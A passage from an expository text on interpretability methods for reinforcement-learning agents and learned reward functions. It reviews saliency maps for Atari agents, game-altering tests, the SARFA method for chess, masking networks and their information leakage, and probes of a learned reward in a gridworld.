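This is the partial dependence value. For the function x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), each feature gets 1.5, for a total of 3, although the output is 2. For a function that returns x₂ and ignores x₁, the first feature still gets 0.5. Dropping the usual requirements therefore has drawbacks, at least with this choice of attributions for the boxes. With one input, the same choice gives 1 for both f and g at x = 1, so it doesn't answer the applicant's question either.

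Other choices are possible, and the framework doesn't determine which is right. Taimeskhanov and Garreau offer a way to optimise the choice for linear models, but it requires knowing in advance which features are truly important, and they acknowledge that this isn't always known.

The framework also allows negative weights, which make a more useful attribution possible. One such attribution gives the output at x a weight of +1 and the output at x − 0.1 a weight of −1, so it is just the difference between the results of two queries to the model. At x = 1 it equals 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for f and 1 − 1.08 = −0.08 for g, and the signs correctly show that f is rising and g is falling. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the attribution isn't complete.

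## Atari agents: heat maps of the value estimate, and what happened when the game was altered

Bilodeau and colleagues advised researchers to choose an exact question and then query the model with altered inputs. Video games suit this advice because a researcher can alter either the picture on the screen or the game that produces it. Most of the work uses games for the Atari 2600 console. The agent receives the screen as a grid of pixels and learns by trial and error which joystick actions earn points.

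### Blurring one patch at a time

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) studied agents whose network outputs both a policy (the "actor") and a value estimate V (the "critic"). V estimates the future reward the agent can expect from the current screen if it follows that policy. The network also has a memory that carries information from earlier frames.

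To find out which parts of the screen V depends on, they blurred a small patch of the current frame and ran the network again. The altered frame is a mixture of two pictures:

altered frame = I · (1 − M) + A · M

I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that sets the proportions at each pixel. The mask is 1 at the chosen point (i, j) and fades with distance, to about 0.6 five pixels away and 0.14 ten pixels away. Only the area around the point therefore becomes blurred. The saliency of that point is half the squared change in the value estimate:

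saliency at (i, j) = ½ · [V(original) − V(altered)]²

For example, if blurring the ball changed V from 2.0 to either 1.6 or 2.4, the saliency would be ½ · 0.4² = 0.08. Squaring removes the sign of the change, so unlike Stockfish's piece values, the heat map doesn't show whether the blurred object is good or bad for the agent.

The map for the policy uses the same blur and adds up the squared changes in the scores the network gives the actions before converting them to probabilities. The frames are 80 by 80 pixels, so blurring around every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 extra runs of the network per frame.

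An older approach covers the patch with a grey square. This removes the patch's contents but also adds a new colour and sharp edges, which may affect the network's output. Greydanus and colleagues give the example of a grey square that makes an image classifier more confident that the image shows an elephant. Blurring the ball in Pong mostly makes its position less certain, which is closer to what they wanted to test.

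Blurring a wide empty area changes nothing, so the map gives it a saliency of 0 even if the emptiness matters. Because the method alters one patch at a time, it can also miss interactions between patches, just as single removals missed interactions in Stockfish. It alters only the current frame, so an object may look unimportant if the agent's memory already holds its position.

### Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout

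In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They changed their minds when they saw the saliency maps. As the ball approached, almost nothing was salient except the agent's own paddle, and after the winning shot, almost nothing except the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that worked because the game is predictable, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent.

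That may be right, but the network's memory could also explain why the approaching ball was not salient. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers weakened the contents of that memory by 1% and found that this affected the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. They warned that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

In Space Invaders, the player shoots at rows of aliens, and it was hard to tell whether the agent aimed or just fired into the rows. The policy map marked one alien before the shot, and the value map marked the same alien shortly before it was hit. Greydanus and colleagues took this as evidence of aiming.

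The best-known interpretation of these heat maps comes from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and removes one with each hit. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. At first the value map showed little activity. Twenty frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall, and it kept doing so for the next 70 frames. "Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" describes this as a "tunneling mode" that the agent enters or leaves within a single frame.

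The maps for the policy and the value estimate usually marked quite different regions. During training in Breakout, the policy came to depend on the ball and the paddle, while the value estimate came to depend on the upper left corner, where the tunnel forms. This makes sense because the paddle's next move depends on where the ball is, while future points depend on the wall. A value map is therefore a poor guide to why the agent chose a particular move.

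The maps were also useful for agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts chase the player through a maze, but one agent's policy hardly depended on them. This led the researchers to look at the rewards, and they noticed that there was no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

### Planted hints

None of these readings had a known right answer, so Greydanus and colleagues built a case that did. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the action an expert agent would most probably choose. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions, which an agent could do by using the hints and largely ignoring the game. They trained control agents the same way, but with random hint pixels.

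After three million frames, all the agents played at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games, because the hint pixels were salient only for the agents that could use them.

They also showed Breakout videos of one agent of each kind to 31 students, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

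| Shown to the students | Can't tell | Agent with useful hints | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The control agent was the right answer, and the maps raised the number of students who chose it from 11 to 18. After the plain video, 67.7% of students said the hint-reading agent mainly used the ball. After seeing the maps, the same share said it mainly used the hint pixels.

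The improvement is encouraging, but the study was small. Every student saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice, so some of the change could come from a second viewing. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the control agent, although the cue was a row of green dots that is not part of the original game.

### Forty-six claims, three tests

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers test the explanations they draw from saliency maps. In 11 of the 90 papers they searched, they found 46 claims that used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation for what the agent was doing, and only 3 of the 46 came with any further test.

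Two of the three tests altered the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, researchers suspected an agent of memorising positions, so they placed an extra pellet next to its usual route, and the agent went past without eating the pellet. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of enemies upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. In the third test, they replayed a submarine game several times to check a claim that the agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, and the agent did usually die of suffocation.

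Eight of the 46 claims came from Greydanus and colleagues, including those about Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, and none had been tested. Some claims elsewhere in the survey may be untestable as written. For example, one paper reported that an agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is hard to say what observation would show that the agent had not misunderstood it.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in three parts, each of which can turn out to be false: which object is salient, what the agent has therefore learned to recognise, and what behaviour results. In this form, the tunnel story becomes "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in it steering the ball there".

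### Changing the pixels and changing the game

A saliency method is already an experiment, since it changes the input and measures the output, but it changes only pixels. Breakout draws each frame from a hidden state that records where the ball and paddle are and which bricks remain, and no state of the game would produce a blurred ball. The network's response to such a frame may reveal little about normal play. Stockfish's piece removals had the same problem when they left positions that cannot occur in chess.

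Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game's state and had the game render the new screen. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. Ideally, such a change leaves the concept being tested intact. Mirroring the Breakout screen, for example, moves everything but preserves the tunnel and its distance from the ball. If the agent recognises tunnels in general, the mirrored tunnel should be about as salient as the original. Other changes alter too much at once. Moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy, so it would be unclear which change caused the effect.

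They trained their own agents, which had no memory, and made three kinds of map for each altered game. The first used gradients, the second used the blur method, and the third covered whole objects with the background colour.

### The tunnel in Breakout

They started with a frame in which the tunnel was highly salient, as the tunnel story predicts. When they mirrored only the bricks, the saliency did not move to the new tunnel. It still did not move when they also mirrored the ball and the paddle, which kept all the relative positions the same.

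Next they shifted the bricks sideways in small steps. The tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. The paddle was on the right in this frame, so they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left, and the pattern was still lopsided. They concluded that saliency depended heavily on location. Saliency had risen where a tunnel formed, but this didn't show that the tunnel had caused the rise.

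This result undermines the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels. The agent could still aim at tunnels on one side, because an agent that always digs there has no need to recognise a tunnel on the other. Atrey and colleagues also measured saliency, not where the ball went, so the agent might still have used the moved tunnel.

### The displayed score in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game like Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, even though the score has no effect on play. The agent may have learned to associate a rising score with reward. Alternatively, it may have used the score to track how far along its usual route it was, since Amidar is so predictable that each score could correspond to a particular point on that route.

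To test whether the agent used the score as a guide, Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaged over 50 runs. The rewards changed in all four cases, typically because the agent died early. The saliency of the score, however, followed almost the same course as in the unaltered game. These are the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency:

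| Displayed score | Covering objects | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Falling steadily from 3,000 | 0.12 | −0.09 |

According to the paper's text, all but one of the correlations in the first column are statistically insignificant, but the p-values in its appendix show all but one to be significant. The correlations are weak either way, since even one of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

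The map correctly marked the score as something the network depended on, and changing the score did disrupt the agent. But it could not show how the agent used the score, because the maps were nearly identical even when the agent behaved very differently.

### The enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues watched the maps and thought that enemies became more salient as they got closer to the player, which would suggest that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. The researchers measured the distance and saliency of each of the five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies closer or farther away.

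Their main results come from the method that covers objects. In normal play, its correlations were weak and had mixed signs, and after the enemies were moved they were all close to zero. The blur method's results are in the appendix, and they are more interesting. A negative number means that closer enemies were more salient:

| Enemy | Normal play | After moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
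| 2 | −0.19 | +0.13 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.22 | +0.03 |

The paper concludes that an enemy's distance and its salience were not correlated, but in the blur maps from normal play, closer enemies were somewhat more salient in all five cases. When the researchers set the distance themselves, the pattern largely disappeared, and only enemy 1 still showed a small effect. So something else that varies during play, such as where in the maze the encounters happen, probably produced most of the correlation.

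### What finding a planted cue proves

The hint-pixel experiment and the interventions in Breakout and Amidar are compatible because they test different kinds of claims. Blurring directly tests whether the output depends on certain pixels, because it changes those pixels and checks the output. It is therefore unsurprising that the method found the hints, though this was worth confirming. The claim that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels is about what would happen with other walls and other tunnels, so maps of ordinary play can't settle it, however many there are.

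Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in the case of the hint pixels, where they had planted the answer themselves. The planted cue was also unusually easy to interpret, because a highlighted row of dots that has nothing to do with Breakout immediately looks suspicious, unlike a spurious feature that is a normal part of the game.

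*HackAtari* describes Pong agents that learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, presumably because the opponent's paddle usually follows the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the importance maps of such agents mark the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a player aiming the ball past its opponent. These agents easily beat the normal game but could no longer return the ball when the researchers made the opponent invisible. The maps correctly marked all three objects as important, but a reader would still have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the agents played.

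Altered games have since become a standard test. *HackAtari* (2024) offers 50 variations on 16 Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) used such variations to test agents that receive a list or simplified picture of the objects instead of the raw screen. These agents coped better when the game looked different, but many still relied on shortcuts that failed when it behaved differently.

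### Testing the maps without a story

Researchers can also check whether a map marks the right pixels without interpreting it. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on 1,000 frames from each of four games. The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the future reward for each action instead of returning a separate V.

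They first ran the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues designed for image classifiers. The blur method did worse than most, because its maps changed little when they randomised the output layer's weights. Using black circles instead of blurs hardly helped, but counting only the change for the chosen action helped a great deal. The original policy formula adds up the changes for all actions, so a blur that raised every action's raw score equally would give high saliency even though the probabilities stayed the same. The formula for V has only one output, so it avoids this fault.

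For the second test, Huber and colleagues covered the whole screen and uncovered it about 1.2% at a time, starting with the most salient pixels. If the map is right, the agent's estimate should recover quickly. When they used a black cover and measured the estimated value, the blur maps beat random maps in all four games, though sometimes narrowly. The blur maps scored 0.66 against 0.53 for random maps in Pac-Man, and 0.58 against 0.51 in Frostbite. Maps made with black squares scored 3.08 in Pac-Man and 5.65 in Frostbite.

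Maps made with black squares have an unfair advantage when the cover used to test them is also black, and they did badly when the cover was random noise. Blurring was supposed to make the maps less dependent on such choices, but its results also varied with the cover. Every map therefore shows sensitivity to one kind of change, and the researcher has to decide whether that change is relevant.

The methods also differed in what they explained. In the inspected maps, the method that worked best for the choice of action never marked the displayed score, while all the others regularly did. The score is a good sign of how well a game is going but is little help in choosing the next move.

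### From single frames to attention profiles

More recent studies tend to measure many maps instead of interpreting a few. One study covered in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared agents' maps with records of where people look, and found that the two became more alike as the agents learned. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) adds up the saliency of each object's pixels, averages it over frames, and tracks each object's share during training. It uses the same 50 frames throughout, so any change in the shares must come from the network's weights.

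They applied this to four training algorithms in Breakout, with ten agents for each. Early on, before their results improved, all the agents shifted from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle. Later, the bricks' share rose to around 60% for DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but stayed at around 20% for A2C and PPO.

This suggested a prediction, which Beylier and colleagues tested by changing the colour of the bricks. They measured the relative change in reward:

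Δr = (reward with new colours − normal reward) / normal reward

A Δr of 0 means no effect, and −1 means the agent scores nothing. For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr came close to −1 during training, while for A2C and PPO it stayed near 0. Recolouring the score display and the wall above it, which have a similar number of pixels, made no measurable difference to any of the four agents.

They traced part of the contrast to the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN learn from repeatedly. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25% to 60%, and DQN agents with small buffers performed better with the new colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

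A second experiment used a custom Pong with two balls. In one version the second ball didn't affect the score, and in another the agent gained a point for hitting it and lost one for missing it. The researchers then gave trained agents 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of saliency. When the second ball was worthless, they still played it some of the time, and it kept some of its saliency.

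In these experiments, the map provides a hypothesis and a change to the game tests it, which is how Atrey and colleagues said saliency maps should be used. The conclusions are narrower than the tunnel story. The colour test shows that DQN agents depend on what the bricks look like, but it doesn't show what they use the bricks for.

The profiles have their own weaknesses. Someone has to define the objects in advance, and the list doesn't include relations such as the distance between the ball and the paddle. An object's share also depends partly on how many pixels it covers. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball, its share was already larger before training began.

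The numbers also depend on the saliency method. The main results use layer-wise relevance propagation, with the blur method as one of three cross-checks. The blur method also showed DQN and QR-DQN relying heavily on the bricks, but in the two-ball Pong it put more than 60% of the saliency on the background. All these profiles describe the network's last hidden layer, which the policy and the value estimate share in A2C and PPO, so they don't isolate what the value estimate depends on.

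Researchers still lack a complex system whose workings they know completely, which would let them check a map against the truth without planting a cue. Maier and colleagues have built two software versions of the Atari console for this purpose. Both reproduce the memory and screen of 64 games exactly and allow gradients to pass from the screen back to the program's individual bytes. A researcher could use a gradient method to identify which byte controls the colour of a pixel, then look up the correct answer. So far Maier and colleagues have shown this only for a few examples, such as the path from the joystick to the screen. The console is also a program that people wrote, so a method that explains it correctly could still fail on a network that learned to play its games.

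## Chess moves: explaining a choice instead of a score

Maps of an Atari agent's value estimate and maps of its policy usually marked different parts of the screen. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess position that shows why. White is to move, and Stockfish plays Bb6, moving a bishop to b6. The bishop now attacks Black's rook on a5 and queen on c7 at once, and White's knight on a4 protects it. White's queen on d1 has no part in this tactic, but removing it changes the score enormously because White loses a whole queen's worth of material.

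A saliency map of the score should therefore mark White's queen, but a map explaining the choice of Bb6 should not, because Bb6 compares just as well with White's other moves when the queen is removed.

### Why the two maps differ

Let Q(s, a) be the value of making move a in position s, and suppose an engine plays the move with the highest value. If removing a piece lowers every move's value by 9 pawns, the score also falls by 9, but the ranking of the moves stays the same, so the engine makes the same choice.

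Two older methods don't account for this. The value map from the Atari work, adapted to remove pieces instead of blurring, squares the change in the score. Iyer and colleagues' 2018 method measures how much the chosen move's value drops when a piece is removed. Both mark the queen. The Atari policy map does better in this respect, but it adds up the changes for all moves, so it marks a black pawn on c6 whose removal makes a different move, Bb4, more attractive.

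In the chess example, a piece matters to the score but not to the choice. An explanation of the score can also miss features that do matter to the choice. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes a game of noughts and crosses in which the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. A perfect player always draws against this opponent, so a perfect value function returns 0 for every position. The Shapley values of that score are therefore 0 for all nine squares, including the two that force the block.

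A feature can affect an agent's choice without helping the agent do well. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, explain an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and the agent's predictions of those outcomes separately. In their example, a car reaches a junction where a sign shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles. Together, the arrow and the distance raise the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, so each gets +0.25 for its effect on behaviour. But the two roads are equally long, so both features get 0 for their effect on the car's expected reward. A value network's score is a prediction, so even a perfect explanation of it may not explain the agent's behaviour or the outcomes.

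### How SARFA rates a piece

Puri and colleagues call their own method SARFA, for "specific and relevant feature attribution". It rates one piece at a time for a chosen move, written â:

1. Remove the piece from position s to get s′. Find the values of all moves that are legal in both positions.
2. Convert the values into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between them:

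   P(s, â) = e^Q(s, â) / [sum over all moves a of e^Q(s, a)]

3. Calculate how far the chosen move's probability falls:

   Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

4. Leave out the chosen move and apply the softmax to the others, before the removal (R) and after it (R′). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much these probabilities have changed:

   D = sum over the other moves a of R′(a) · ln[R′(a) / R(a)]

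5. Convert D into a similarity, which is 1 if nothing changed and approaches 0 as D grows:

   K = 1 / (1 + D)

6. Take the harmonic mean of Δp and K, which is low if either of them is low:

   saliency = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Δp makes the result specific to the chosen move, so a piece that affects all moves equally gets 0. K is meant to filter out pieces like the c6 pawn, whose removal lowers the relative value of Bb6 only because Bb4 improves (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2020, *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*).

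### A worked example

Suppose White has only three moves: Bb6, Bb4 and the quiet pawn move h3. These values, in pawns, are invented:

| Board | Bb6 | h3 | Bb4 | Δp | D | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full position | 3 | 2 | 0 | | | | |
| Without White's queen | −6 | −7 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Without White's knight | −3 | −1 | −3 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Without Black's c6 pawn | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.59 | 1.84 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

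In the full position, the probability of Bb6 is e³ / (e³ + e² + e⁰) = 20.09 / 28.47 = 0.71. Removing the queen lowers all three values by 9, so the probability doesn't change. Removing the knight lowers the values of the other two moves by 3 but lowers the value of Bb6 by 6, because Black can now take the bishop as well. The probability of Bb6 falls to 0.11, and the knight's saliency is 0.75.

The two older methods instead rank the queen first. Half the squared change in the score is 40.5 for the queen, 8 for the knight and 2 for the pawn. The Iyer method gives 9, 6 and 0, so the pawn correctly scores zero.

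SARFA reduces the pawn's saliency without eliminating it, and it works well only when the move that improves after the pawn is removed was previously a poor alternative. Suppose that h3 had started at 0 and Bb4 at 2, and that removing the pawn again raised Bb4 to 5. The pawn's saliency would then be 0.71, almost as high as the knight's, because Bb4 would already have had 88% of the probability among the other moves, and improving it further would hardly change their distribution.

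SARFA's scores also depend on the unit of the engine's values. If the values in the table were in centipawns, the softmax would give the top move a probability near 1 for almost any lead, and SARFA would give the knight 1.00 and the pawn 0.01. Comparing two such maps therefore requires knowing how each engine scales its values.

The formula doesn't work for every piece. Removing the bishop makes Bb6 illegal, so Δp is undefined for the piece that moves. But Puri and colleagues show a map that highlights a moving queen, so their program presumably handles this case separately. If removing a piece makes the chosen move relatively better, Δp is negative, and a harmonic mean makes little sense for negative numbers.

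SARFA can draw a different map for each move in the same position. When Puri and colleagues mapped the three best moves in one position, the pawn on g7 stood out only for Qd4, the move that protects it. A map of the score can't distinguish between moves this way because the position has only one score.

But like Stockfish's old piece values, SARFA can miss interactions between pieces and can't mark an empty square. Puri and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest testing empty squares by adding pieces.

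### Forty players and fifteen puzzles

To find out whether the maps help people, Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came either without a map or with one of three kinds:

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
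| Iyer | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players did best with SARFA, but with either of the other maps they did worse than with no map. With the Iyer map they solved fewer than half as many puzzles and took about 25 seconds longer. Puri and colleagues say that the Greydanus maps often confused people by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. They call the Iyer maps "marginally better than showing no saliency maps", but their table shows the opposite. They also claim that SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25% and cuts the time by 31% compared with existing approaches, but no comparison in the table gives either figure.

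These inconsistencies make the exact numbers less trustworthy. The table also has no margins of error. If every player tried every puzzle and the four conditions were equally common, each percentage comes from about 150 answers. The 16-point gap between SARFA and no map would then be unlikely to arise by chance, though answers from the same player aren't independent.

The study also measures whether a map helps players solve puzzles, which is narrower than whether it helps them understand Stockfish. SARFA explains the move that Stockfish chose, which is normally the answer in a puzzle with one solution. Its map is therefore a hint derived from the solution, and a good hint would help even if players learned nothing from it about how Stockfish works. The Iyer map also starts from the chosen move, so knowing the answer isn't enough to produce a useful hint. The study does show that a plausible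 map can do harm, so someone who adds a heat map to a chess program can't assume that players will ignore a bad one.

### What agreement with experts measures

Puri and colleagues also built a dataset so that maps could be compared without recruiting new volunteers. Three experts with ratings above 2200 marked the pieces important to the single correct move in each of 100 puzzles. A piece counted as important if at least two experts marked it.

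SARFA's area under the curve (AUC) on this dataset was 0.92, which means that a randomly chosen important piece had a 92% chance of getting a higher saliency than a randomly chosen unimportant one. SARFA matched the experts' choices more closely than the two older methods did, and the harmonic mean of Δp and K worked better than either one alone or three other ways of combining them. The AUC was still 0.92 after the researchers removed a random piece that either the experts or SARFA had rated unimportant.

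*Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), the web page for the data, presents the marks as what experts pay attention to, which is different from what the engine used. Huber and colleagues object that the dataset tests whether a map matches human reasoning, not whether it is faithful to the agent.

In a puzzle, the two often coincide because the tactic itself determines which pieces matter. Without the knight on a4, Bb6 loses a bishop, whoever is playing. Any strong engine would probably produce a similar map, however it worked internally. The experiments used Stockfish 10, which combined a hand-written evaluation with a search and had no neural network. So the 0.92 is good evidence that SARFA finds the pieces a tactic depends on, but little evidence of how a learned evaluation function arrives at its score. Agreement with experts would be least useful as a test for an engine that had learned a bad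 habit, since an accurate map of that habit would not match the experts' choices.

Huber and colleagues' tests on Atari agents come closer to measuring faithfulness. They blacked out the screen, then uncovered it starting with the areas each map marked as most important. As they did this, they also measured the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the agent's average prospects. SARFA gave the best results for the advantage in three of the four games. It did much worse on the value than simply covering patches did, as expected of a method that ignores changes common to all actions. When the screen was covered with random noise instead of black, SARFA's maps did worse than random ones in all four games, unless the maps had also been made with noise.

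Their appendix leaves some doubt about which formula they tested, because it defines K as the divergence D itself instead of 1/(1 + D). Taken literally, that definition would reverse the filter, giving the knight in the worked example 0 and the pawn about 0.9. It may be only a slip in the description.

### Playing from a board with hidden squares

Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, object to removing pieces at all, because even a small change can turn a chess position into a very different one. They also tried Grad-CAM, but it left many pieces unmarked even though those pieces probably affected the network's output. Instead, they train a network that has to play from a partly hidden board, so that the visible squares are the explanation. They call the result an information importance map.

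The system has two parts. A masking network looks at the whole board and gives each input a probability of staying visible. There are 768 inputs, one for each combination of the 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece (six for each colour). A random draw then decides which inputs to hide, and a playing network receives only what is left. Training adjusts both networks together to minimise

loss = error in the move probabilities + λ · (sum of all the visibility probabilities)

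The second term penalises the masking network for showing too much, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The map displays each square's visibility probability, so a square with a probability of 0.3 is visible in about 30% of the draws.

Hammersborg and Strümke cite an estimate that training a strong chess network from scratch takes about 12 million games. They instead trained the playing network to imitate the move probabilities of an existing Leela Chess Zero network. These probabilities give more information per position than a single played move, and they used only about 2.05 million games.

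They report examples instead of a success rate. In most of the puzzles they show, the visible squares included what a player needs to find the solution. In positions from famous games, including Garry Kasparov's first game against Deep Blue, the maps marked most of the immediate threats and left out pieces that seemed irrelevant.

In one puzzle, White can give mate in one move, but the black king had low importance. Hammersborg and Strümke suspected that the playing network could infer the king's position because a rook and king often stand in that arrangement. When they moved the king to a less usual square, its importance rose. In another puzzle, the bishop that had to make the winning move was mostly hidden, and the network apparently did not find the move.

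So a hidden piece may still be relevant. The playing network may have inferred its position from the visible pieces, or the masking network may have hidden it by mistake.

### What the mask can give away

The masking network receives the whole board as input, so its choice of what to show can carry information about what it hides. Hammersborg and Strümke say that the playing network has no way of obtaining information that the mask hides, but this is certain only for the hidden inputs themselves.

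Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this problem in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, using handwritten digits. They trained a selecting network and a predicting network together, and let the selector reveal only one pixel of each image to the predictor. The predictor still classified 96% of the digits correctly. Because one pixel's brightness isn't enough to distinguish ten digits, the selector had classified the digit itself and encoded it in the pixel's location, for example one place for a 3 and another for a 7.

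A chess mask could carry such a code, because with 20 pieces on the board there are more than a million ways to choose which ones to show. Nobody has established that Hammersborg and Strümke's networks use one, but the two researchers concede that the penalty may lead to "obfuscation of information" instead of its removal. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) describes growing concern about methods that train the two parts together.

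Jethani and colleagues also proved that such methods can leave out a feature that only determines which other features matter. Their example is a blood test for heart damage that a doctor uses to choose between looking at a heart scan and a chest X-ray. The selector can use the test result to pick the right image, then reveal the image and hide the result. In chess, a pawn that determines whether White should attack on the left or the right could similarly disappear from the map.

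Even without a hidden code, the method explains a new network, not the original. The playing network imitates Leela from incomplete boards, so it may rely on different pieces than Leela does. Penalizing visible squares more heavily also usually makes its predictions less accurate. Many combinations of the two networks were unstable in training until Hammersborg and Strümke shrank the masking network and slowed its learning.

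In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Hammersborg and Strümke (2024) add that each map covers the probabilities of all moves together, so squares that matter for one move can obscure those that matter for another. SARFA is better in this respect because it explains a particular move. It also leaves the engine unchanged. Hammersborg and Strümke haven't tested their maps on players either.

To prevent the code, Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on random masks, in which each feature has a 50% chance of being visible. Random masks carry no information about the answer, so the predictor can't learn to decode the answer from the mask. The selector then has to choose features that are useful in themselves. For chess, this would require a network that can play sensibly with a random half of the pieces hidden, which is probably much harder to train than one whose masks adapt to it.

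## Learned reward functions: finding what the score really depends on

Training pushes an agent towards whatever its reward function scores highly, so it is worth checking what that function depends on. When developers can't write a good reward function by hand, they train one from human demonstrations or from people's choices between two outcomes, and the learned function may depend on the wrong features. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a system that learns to drive by watching a person. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the system may learn to reward braking when the light is on, even though the light is never the reason for braking.

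Developers usually check a learned reward function by training an agent on it and watching how the agent behaves. If the agent behaves badly, the reward function may be wrong, or training may have failed to find good behaviour even though the reward function is sound. Inspecting the function directly avoids this ambiguity, and developers can do it before training an agent.

Michaud and colleagues also expect reward functions to be easier to understand than policies. They borrow an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will get there. This argument is about the goal itself, though, and a network that has learned the goal can still be a black box. Many of the networks that score written answers have billions of parameters.

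### A goal that disappears from view

The first experiment used a gridworld, a simple game on a small grid, in which each state is a grey image of 11 by 11 pixels. A goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for moving onto it and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues trained a network R(s, s′) to predict this reward from the states before and after a move, s and s′. The training examples came from an expert agent and were labelled with the correct rewards, which makes the task easier than learning from people, whose judgements contain errors.

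The agent hides the goal when it stands on it, so the correct rule has to locate the goal in s and then check whether the agent covers that spot in s′. But a gradient map showed that the network was sensitive almost entirely to the pixels of s′. Michaud and colleagues therefore guessed that it had learned a different rule, which returns 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in s′ and 1 otherwise. With only one goal on the grid, this rule is always right, because the goal disappears exactly when the agent reaches it.

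They tested the guess with inputs that the game would never produce:

| Hand-made input | Correct reward | Guessed rule | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | About 1 |
| Two goals, one just reached | 1 | 0 | About 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | 0 | A large negative number |

The first two results match the guess. The third agrees with it only in direction, because it is below 0 and the guessed rule never returns a negative value. The network seems to subtract something for each visible goal, and training could not correct this because the examples never showed more than one goal.

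The map narrowed the search to s′ but could not show what the network did with those pixels, so the hand-made inputs were used to test that. Michaud and colleagues recommend this order in general, with saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and counterfactual inputs to test them, because the inputs take longer to build. They report that integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM and Shapley values worked poorly in their setting.

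### The score display in Seaquest

The second experiment used two Atari games, Breakout and the submarine game Seaquest. The learned function takes the four latest frames as input and should return 1 when the player has just scored and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues computed saliency maps for it with the blur method that Greydanus and colleagues had used on agents.

In Breakout, the ball was usually the most salient object. This is reasonable, because a point is likely when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them. In Seaquest, the most salient region was the score display.

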